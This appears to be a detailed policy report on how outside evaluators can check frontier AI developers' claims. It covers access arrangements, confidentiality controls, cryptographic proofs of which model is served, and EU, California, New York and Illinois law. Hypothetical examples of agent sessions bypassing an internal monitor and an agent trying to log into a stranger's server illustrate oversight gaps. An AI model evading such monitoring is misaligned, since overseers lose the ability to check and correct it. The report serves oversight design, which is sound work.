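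In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different option, an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another under government supervision. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. Such a body could run the same tests on every model, which no single evaluator can do now, and its staff would know the technology.

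The AI Evaluator Forum insists in its letter that companies should neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them. A body that the leading developers control would fail that condition. It might still be a good place to agree on test methods and reporting formats, provided other organisations did the testing or a regulator with real authority supervised it.

Musk has suggested that rival companies, including "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and computing power to do this, and an incentive to find flaws. But companies most want to keep their methods from rivals, so the testers would probably get only shallow access. Each company would also know that a rival it criticized would later test its own models, which might discourage it from reporting flaws.

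### A few insiders or many outsiders

Selecting evaluators better would not determine what they examine. OpenAI's first pilots concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These are good subjects for embedded teams, but the resulting reports would not cover a case in which an AI system wrongly rejected someone for a job.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. An audit can fully comply with such a law without helping applicants. In October, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would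 produce meaningful oversight.

People outside the company often notice harms that nobody commissioned them to look for. ProPublica had no invitation from Northpointe when it examined the COMPAS risk scores. Numbers help as well. Suppose a public chatbot has a flaw that an expert evaluator would find half the time, while each of 50 outside researchers has only a 3% chance of finding it. If the researchers work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

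1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The company would also find it much harder to win over 50 researchers than one. But the advantage of having many researchers shrinks if they all run the same tests, and it disappears for anything they cannot access. For example, if some agent sessions bypass the company's internal monitor, each researcher's chance of discovering this is close to zero, and adding another thousand researchers makes almost no difference.

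A few embedded evaluators should check a company's internal claims, and as many people as possible should test what the public can already use. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also says that embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, public transparency and wider access for researchers. The danger is that a company could cite its embedded evaluators as a reason to refuse access to everyone else.

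Outside researchers also face legal risk. A developer's terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries this to test a safety claim could lose the account or be sued. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose treating flaws in AI models roughly as the software industry treats security holes. Researchers would submit reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run broad programmes for receiving the reports and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who kept to the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

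A safe harbour adds little risk for a company, since malicious users ignore the terms of service anyway, but it needs clear limits. For example, a researcher who finds a way to extract other people's conversations should stop after showing that it works, report it privately and give the developer time to fix it. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so it would not protect a researcher whose test damaged somebody else's computers.

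Some researchers need data that isn't public but don't need to be embedded in the company. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to very large online platforms and search engines, lets such researchers apply to a national regulator for access. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data is necessary and will be kept safe, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

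Unlike in the AI pilots, the researcher proposes the question and someone other than the company judges the application. A sociologist could therefore ask how a chatbot answers teenagers who mention self-harm, even if the company would never have picked the subject. The method would work less well for a claim about internal monitoring, because it provides only data, and the evaluator would also need to start test sessions and talk to engineers. An evaluator who must specify the data in advance also cannot ask for a log that nobody outside the company knows about.

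### Too few people

All of this needs qualified people, who are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and Charnock and colleagues were still worried about the shortage in 2026. Apollo's pilot takes six people for four months. If five developers each hosted two teams of that size all year, they would need 60 people full-time, in addition to those testing new releases.

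Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, proposes a stricter standard. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot check the work of a specialist whose skills it lacks. Few nonprofits could hire on that scale, but several organisations could cover the roles between them, which is another reason for the letter's demand that companies host more than one.

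Accreditation could make the shortage worse at first by excluding small groups that lack the paperwork. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have. It would be wise to set the requirements by task, because someone who reads incident reports for signs of harm to children needs different skills from someone who attacks a monitor to test it, and only the second needs deep access to the company's systems. Many people can do the work on public products, and giving it to them would free specialists for the rest.

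### Assigning the access

A developer, ideally with a regulator or a clearinghouse making the choices in steps 3 and 4, could assign access in this order:

1. *List who would suffer if the claim were false.* For "our monitor reads 99% of agent sessions", that includes other companies whose systems an agent might attack. For "our model treats job applicants fairly", it includes applicants. Ask at least one group that represents them what they would want checked.
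2. *Open whatever can safely be open.* Publish the claim in checkable form, and give anyone who tests the public product a safe harbour and a place to send reports. Deployers should be free to publish failures they find, so their contracts must not forbid it.
3. *Offer data for specific questions.* Academics and civil society groups apply with a question, and someone outside the company decides. A refusal comes with a reason, which the applicant may publish.
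4. *Reserve live systems and staff for claims that need them.* Use at least two organisations, and let the company choose no more than one. Security vetting can exclude a person but should not let the company pick the replacement.
5. *Check for conflicts in both directions.* Team members disclose jobs, consulting and investments from the past four years, including those with competitors, and any current job talks. Anyone in such talks leaves the team. Nobody joins the company or a rival for a year afterward.
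6. *Fix the term and the money in advance.* The company cannot cut either one because of a finding, and part of each team rotates every year.
7. *Pass questions between the groups.* When a member of the public reports that an agent tried to log in to a stranger's server, the embedded team looks for that session in the company's records. If the session is missing, the team has found a gap in the monitoring that it might never have thought to test.

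## Protecting secrets during a review

An evaluator who searches a company's records for one agent session will also come across customers' conversations, plans for unreleased models and engineers' complaints about one another. Companies have good reasons to keep some records from outsiders, such as those that describe a training method, but they can also use the label "commercially sensitive" to withhold an email because it is embarrassing.

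### Which reasons justify which limits

Developers often ask to limit what an evaluator can see when their reasons justify only limiting what the evaluator can publish.

| Reason for withholding | What it justifies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could steal the model's weights | Limits on access | Evaluators can run tests on the weights without being able to copy them |
| Competitors could learn a method | Mostly limits on publication | Evaluators with no ties to a rival can read about the method and leave it out of their report |
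| Criminals could use a dangerous finding | Limits on publication | Evaluators can't judge a weakness they aren't allowed to see |
| The records contain personal data | Limits on access to names and other identifying details | Evaluators can do most checks with these masked |
| An opponent could use a document in court | Neither, except for lawyers' advice | The facts about a safeguard are what the evaluator came to check |
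| The finding would embarrass the company | Neither | A review that can't embarrass the company can't test its claims |

Model weights deserve the strictest protection because nobody can undo their theft. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this leak as its example of accidental exposure. The framework was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with funding from Google and advice from 39 experts.

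The framework rates how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft. Access to training data carries a high risk of "capability reconstruction", in which a rival learns enough about the company's methods to build a similar model. Even ordinary queries carry a medium risk of theft, since a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor.

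Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their list of access types leaves out interviews and decision records, so a company can't use it to justify keeping evaluators away from its staff.

Leaks to competitors are also a real concern, but companies already manage that risk in other settings. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (people hired to break into their systems). A company that would show a document to a potential acquirer needs a good argument for withholding it from a vetted evaluator on similar terms.

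Companies tend to cite their most respectable reason for withholding information, so an evaluator should ask for a reason for each item withheld, and then for the narrowest restriction that addresses that reason. For example, if an incident report mentions where the company stores its model weights, the company can redact that line and hand over the rest.

### Controls on the evaluators

American bank examiners may by law inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, but they can face criminal charges for revealing borrowers' names without permission. At an AI company, an evaluator's access and duty of secrecy usually depend only on a contract, so the wording of each control matters more. Developers also operate most of the controls, and in Hurel and colleagues' table they are solely responsible for every technical one.

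The company first vets the evaluators, checking who they are, whom they have worked for and whether their organisation can keep a secret. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing the evaluator's own security before granting any access. This is reasonable, but a company can block a review by delaying the vetting. If vetting takes eight weeks and the model comes out in six, the evaluators can't examine it before release, even if the company never formally rejects them. The agreement needs to set a deadline for vetting and require the company to give a written reason for each rejection.

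The company may also issue evaluators its own laptops, which it can update, lock and wipe. An outsider's poorly protected account can let an attacker in. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from the supplier Salesloft's chatbot, which connected to Salesforce, and had used them to take large volumes of customers' data. But a company laptop may not run the evaluators' software, and the company may be able to read anything typed on it, including private test questions and draft criticisms. Evaluators could view the company's data on its laptop and write on their own computers, with rules on what may pass between them.

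Under the principle of least privilege, each account gives access only to what its user's task requires, and it should expire automatically when the task ends. An evaluator checking logs doesn't need permission to edit them, and one who needs to fine-tune a model can work on an isolated copy. But a company could define the task too narrowly, for example as "the monitoring logs of the main cluster", which would leave the evaluator no way to discover sessions on a second cluster. A good compromise is to let evaluators see the list of all systems and the number of sessions on each, and to restrict only the contents.

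The company can show its most sensitive material in a secure room. This practice is well tested in American patent cases, where one company's experts often have to read a rival's source code. The federal court for the Northern District of California publishes a model order for such cases, under which the code sits on a computer in a secure room without internet access and visitors may not copy it to any device. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which part of the audit team would view certain information on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues add that such physical controls can make showing evaluators sensitive systems safer than giving them remote access.

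A secure room can also make the work impossible, for example if the company opens it for only two hours a week or supplies a million pages of transcripts with no search function. The Californian order guards against this by requiring a searchable format and access for the experts during normal business hours. An AI evaluator will often also need computing power in the room to analyse long transcripts.

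Activity logs record which files the evaluators opened and what they ran. They deter theft and can clear an evaluator whom the company wrongly suspects of a leak. But if the managers under review can read the logs, they will know what the evaluators are looking for and can prepare answers. Seeing a search as it happens would also alert the team to a surprise sample of sessions. The patent order lets the code's owner watch the visitors only to prevent unauthorised copying. An AI company could likewise send the logs to security staff who don't report to the team under review.

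The last control covers notes and copies. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data after the review, and Charnock and colleagues suggest limits on what leaves the site. If these rules are too strict, evaluators cannot defend their findings. For example, if a company disputes a report six months later and the evaluators have destroyed the transcripts behind it, readers cannot tell who is right. The company could instead keep a sealed copy of the evidence while the evaluator keeps a hash of it.

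Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's model Additional Protocol, a country may arrange "managed access" for inspectors to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon. It may restrict what inspectors see, but the restrictions must not stop them from doing what is necessary to establish credibly that the site has no undeclared nuclear material. An agreement between an AI company and an evaluator could set the same limit. If a restriction prevented the evaluator from reaching a conclusion about a claim, the company would have to offer another way to check it, or the evaluator would report the claim as unverified.

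### When a court wants the report

Legal exposure is harder to manage, because the company and the evaluator can't settle it between themselves. In 2019, a hacker took data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. The bank's lawyers hired Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate, and customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. American law generally protects documents that a party prepares because of a lawsuit, and Capital One argued that this protection covered the report. In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order a month later.

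The court's reasoning unsettles other companies. Capital One had Mandiant on retainer before the breach and had classed the retainer as a business expense rather than a legal one. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even if nobody had sued. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which made it look even more like an ordinary business document. Sharing a report widely helps an organisation learn from it, but in this case it also weakened the argument for keeping the report out of court.

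A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI company to commission reviews through a law firm, show the results to very few people and hear the worst findings by phone. These steps make it less likely that a damaging document will reach a court, but they also make it less likely that the engineers will hear about the problem and fix it. The legal risk affects what engineers write long before any review, since one who writes "our monitor misses a sixth of all sessions" may be creating evidence for a future opponent in court. Keeping the findings only in evaluators' notes wouldn't remove the risk, because a court can order evaluators to produce those too.

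Greater secrecy is not obviously the answer, because somebody harmed by an AI agent would have a fair claim to know how it happened, as did the people whose data Capital One lost. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle compelled disclosure. An evaluator could promise to tell the company about any demand immediately, so that the company can contest it, and to hand over no more than the court requires, but neither side can promise to defy the court. The company can also keep its lawyers' advice in separate documents and withhold those, which leaves it fewer excuses for withholding the factual ones.

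American law also lets a bank show legally privileged documents to its regulator without losing the privilege against anyone else, but this doesn't cover what an AI company shows private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create targeted safe harbours for good-faith auditing that don't leave a gap in liability. A law might do this by protecting candid audit reports from use in court while leaving the underlying logs open to the people suing.

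### Checking a model without seeing it

Cryptography can settle a few questions without anyone revealing a secret. The simplest tool is the hash. Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a model on March 3 and hashes the model file with SHA-256, a common method that turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody can recover the weights from those characters, so the evaluator publishes the hash with the test results. On May 10, the evaluator hashes the file on the machines that serve customers. If the two hashes match, the company has deployed the file that the evaluator tested. If they differ, the file has changed, but the hashes don't show whether the company retrained the model or altered one unimportant byte.

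A match also doesn't show how thoroughly the model was tested. An evaluator who asked it ten easy questions would publish the same 64-character hash as one who spent a month attacking it. The hash covers only the model file, so a match wouldn't reveal whether the company had removed a filter or given the model new tools, unless the evaluator hashed those components too. If company staff compute the hash, they could use the March file while a different model answers customers.

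Proving which version is running would close that last gap. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes one hardware-based approach, in which a security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up and reports a hash of the result. A separate server checks this hash and releases the keys that decrypt the weights only if the first server is running approved software.

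The design protects weights well, but outsiders have to trust the parties involved as well as the mathematics. Anthropic would still rely on its computing suppliers for physical security, and whoever runs the key server decides which software counts as approved. Anthropic is exploring letting other parties run independent key servers, and an evaluator could run one. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that hardware schemes shift the trust to the chip's manufacturer.

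### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare presented a method that does not depend on trusted hardware. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. This would expose a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampered with the output. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development.

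In this system, FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For a given reply, the provider then produces a zkSNARK, a compact proof that a computation was carried out correctly. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge, meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the hidden inputs, which here are the weights. *Sable* (2026) presents a rival system without this protection and estimates that that system's proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

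Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, in which the last digits can vary between machines. FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers and looks up the more complicated functions in tables, so each step has only one correct result to prove.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters:

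- The commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100, a powerful AI chip, can prove about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

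A slowdown by a factor of 72 is a big improvement. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Proving every reply would still take far too much computation, but a provider wouldn't need to. If an outsider picked one reply in 1,000 to be proved, after the provider had sent them all, the proofs would add only about 7% to the provider's computation. A provider that often swapped models would soon be asked for a proof it couldn't produce.

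The whole-number version is a stand-in for the model that companies normally serve, but Song explains that the two can give different answers, especially in long texts. When they do, an honest provider would fail to produce a proof, and an outsider couldn't distinguish this from cheating. A provider can avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version, but that means changing its product to suit the proof.

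Song's own system instead checks random samples of the model's ordinary arithmetic, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass every time. Song chose that threshold to catch crude cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. Lowering it to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6.

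FlashProve's guarantees are also less certain for the software than for the protocol. The team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally checked.

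An evaluator who already works inside the company may not need such an elaborate method. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of a model's internal activations, which can reveal that someone changed the model. Song notes that methods of this kind work when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed used to generate the reply. Unlike a customer, who has none of these, an embedded evaluator could have all three.

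None of these methods would reveal the 2,000 missing sessions in the monitoring example, or a secret training run. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers register with an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model, without revealing the model. This would make it hard to rewrite a model's history, but a developer could leave a model off the register. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) observed in June that rules based on training compute still depended on self-reporting because no technical method existed for verifying training, and argues that zero-knowledge proofs could provide one.

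Evaluators have secrets too, such as SecureBio's private test tasks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a collaboration in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A 2024 demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used GPT-2, a small, old model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of sample data in place of a confidential biosecurity test. The newer collaboration involved a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but published only its method and no score.

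## What the law requires developers to document and to open

Nearly all the access covered so far depends on the developer's consent, but governments have begun to make some of it compulsory. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of powerful models to document how they handle serious risks, and the EU can also demand access to the models. The American laws rely much more on documents than the EU's does. A White House accord from September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

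| Regime | What developers must write | Who receives it | Who may check it against the real system | What follows a refusal or a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content | Regulators on request, downstream firms and the public | The European Commission or experts it appoints, with access up to weights and source code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
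| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A safety framework and a report on each high-risk model | The Commission's AI Office | Outside evaluators the developer appoints, with "appropriate" access | The developer must show in some other way that it obeys the act |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use and incident reports | The public and the state's emergency office | Nobody as a matter of routine | Up to $1 million per violation |
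| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework, reports on models and incident reports | The public and the state's financial regulator | Nobody as a matter of routine | At least $1 million at most per violation; sources differ on repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, with the audit from January 2028) | Much the same as California, plus a yearly audit report | The public and the state, both with redactions | An independent auditor, who gets "materials reasonably necessary" | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
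| White House accord (voluntary) | A roadmap and minimum standards for internal controls | The company announces the roadmap | An external auditor, with access left open | No penalty |

### Europe's documents

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has to document it for three groups. Regulators can ask for technical documentation on how the company built, trained and tested the model. Firms that want to build products on the model get a description of what it can and can't do. The public gets a summary of the content used in training. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to AI Tech Connect, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026.

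Only regulators can compare all three sets of documents, and they see the technical documentation only if they ask for it. A software firm that suspects its supplier has oversold a model can complain to the Commission, but it has no right to see the test results.

The act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Developers who sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model, including their reasons for releasing it. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, so it must show compliance in other ways.

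The code also calls for independent external evaluators, with two large exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Commission's workshop on evaluators' qualifications therefore matters in practice, because a very strict definition of "qualified" would make it easier for a developer to use the second exception, while a loose one would admit people who can't do the work.

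Evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues designed their three access packages partly to fill this gap. Until the Commission defines it, a developer could offer 20 business days of ordinary queries and call that appropriate access.

### Europe's power to inspect

Under the AI Act's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model itself if the documents it requested are not enough to determine whether the developer obeyed the law. It may do the same to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

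The article refers only to access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have spent months in court over what that covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes such a dispute less likely. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, a date confirmed by the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may now ask for:

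- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

Developers must also make sure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation. On paper, this requirement is stronger than anything the embedded evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic obtained by agreement, because developers can be fined for violating it.

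Under the final regulation, the Commission may also require a developer to disable logging that would track the Commission's evaluators, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The draft also allowed the Commission to have such logging removed, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. With logging disabled, the developer has to trust the experts' security, which the Commission must assess before appointing them.

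The rules on experts attracted the most detailed criticism. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the broad access and the logging rule but asked for changes elsewhere. Uuk wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. The Commission accepted some of the points:

| Criticism of the draft | Final regulation |
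|---|---|
| Experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest | Each expert must make a declaration |
| The Commission needed a duty to dismiss experts who lose their independence | It may dismiss them, but does not have to |
| A 12-month look-back at contracts was short beside the three years that the EU's medicines agency uses for employment and the five years its food agency uses for declared interests | The Commission considers contracts over at least 12 months, and need only "take into account" what it finds |
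| Experts could go straight to work for a developer afterwards | No cooling-off period |
| The Commission did not have to publish what it found | It still doesn't |
| Evaluations had no minimum length | They still have none |
| The access rules should cover versions of a model without its safeguards | No explicit mention, although the general powers are probably wide enough |
| Downstream firms that complain needed a guarantee of confidentiality | No explicit guarantee |

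Uuk's proposal was less strict about experts who have worked for developers than the table suggests. Because so few people are qualified, it would have let them move directly from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, with stricter rules after that. A 12-month ban on moving back to AI companies would have applied from the start. This seems a sensible way to handle the shortage.

The most serious gap is that no rule requires the Commission to publish even a short summary of an evaluation, although its confidentiality rules protect business secrets in enforcement proceedings. The Commission could therefore examine a model's weights, find that a developer's public claim was false, and never tell the developer's customers.

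It's also unclear how well these powers would work on a claim about a company's conduct. In the monitoring example, the AI Office could request both sets of records, find the 2,000 missing sessions and ask for access to the machines that hosted the model. But Article 92 and the regulation concern access to a *model*, so a developer might argue that its monitoring system is a separate product. Neither provides for interviews with staff, so the Commission would have to rely on written questions to learn why a team had bypassed the system.

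Models that a company uses only internally raise a similar difficulty, because the act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this wording. A developer could therefore contest the Commission's right to examine a powerful internal model.

### California and New York: documents without access

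California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, as the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes. A developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

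Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This is valuable because it covers systems that customers never see. But SB 53 gives the office no right to test the models or read the underlying logs.

Legislators chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader and stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the successor bill "very light-touch". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for AI regulation, but its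 objection is hard to answer. Nobody investigates a false statement until it looks suspicious, and readers can't tell whether a good summary is true from the summary alone.

The most thorough study of the law so far, *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is more hopeful. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published it in November 2026. The study describes SB 53 as a bargain in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify what the developers say. The aim is to produce evidence for later rules without locking in bad ones too early. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

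Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the emergency office that receives the reports. Their account of the bargain is fair, but SB 53 does much more to support trust in developers than to help anyone verify their claims. Because the state receives only summaries, it will have trouble telling whether the law has worked.

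New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Its main duties are that large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, and all frontier developers must publish reports on their models and notify the state's Department of Financial Services of critical safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). Like SB 53, the act requires no outside audit.

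New York may still end up with stronger checks because a new office inside the department will administer the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. The department already examines banks and insurers, so its staff will be familiar with comparing a company's reports with its books. It could start by specifying what a report must contain, such as a denominator for every coverage figure. Its power to require access to a model is less clear.

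### Illinois: an audit of what?

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to write and follow a framework don't start until January 1, 2028.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including risks from internal use and from models that get around oversight. Every year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit whether it met the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosures. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, explain any material deviations, describe the methods and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's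 signature. These requirements are sound and more specific than any in the other two states.

But the act is vague about access. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. Logs, policies and minutes are clearly materials. A model might be one if the word is read broadly, but an interview with an engineer probably isn't, and neither is permission to start a test session to see whether the monitor detects it. An auditor who can only read records could still find missing sessions, but would depend on the company's goodwill to learn why they are missing.

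The developer may also ban copying, limit note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. Those limits are reasonable for a document that describes how to steal a model's weights, but the act doesn't restrict them to such documents. It also doesn't guarantee searchable files or access during normal working hours, both of which the California court's order guarantees for source code.

A bigger problem is that the auditor measures a company largely against its own framework. If two companies each monitor 83% of agent sessions, one that promised 99% in its framework fails, while one that promised to "monitor internal use as appropriate" passes. The first company has told the public far more, but its lawyers will probably recommend the second company's wording next year. Illinois could reduce the incentive to be vague by asking auditors to report any promise too vague to test, as Zhao's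 "undecidable" verdict would.

Auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a slow one could describe models that the developer has already replaced. Once the developer receives the auditor's report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version.

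The state sees little more than the public does. The developer redacts the report, explains the general nature of the redactions where it can, and sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the act exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state might obtain one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, which preserves it for a later investigation.

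Other states are working on rules for who may audit, without requiring audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill, describes two new Californian laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered firms from selling AI audits. One specialist told CIO Dive that California's framework was a first step towards "more required or expected audits". Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to license auditors, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

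### What a false statement costs

Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. SB 53 contains a similar ban. Both make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Honest mistakes deserve some protection, but the exception may discourage developers from checking their own claims. For example, a company can no longer claim 99% monitoring coverage in good faith once it has compared its monitoring logs with its computing records and found a gap. A company that never made the comparison might still qualify for the exception, although a court could decide that failing to check was unreasonable.

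Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's law, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's limit is $1 million. Law firms disagree about New York's limit. DLA Piper gives up to $3 million for repeat violations, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives $1 million per violation.

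These sums are tiny for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour, whereas an EU fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also impose this fine on a developer that refuses to give access or answers a request for documents incompletely. It generally has five years to do so, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent breach of the law and there is a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

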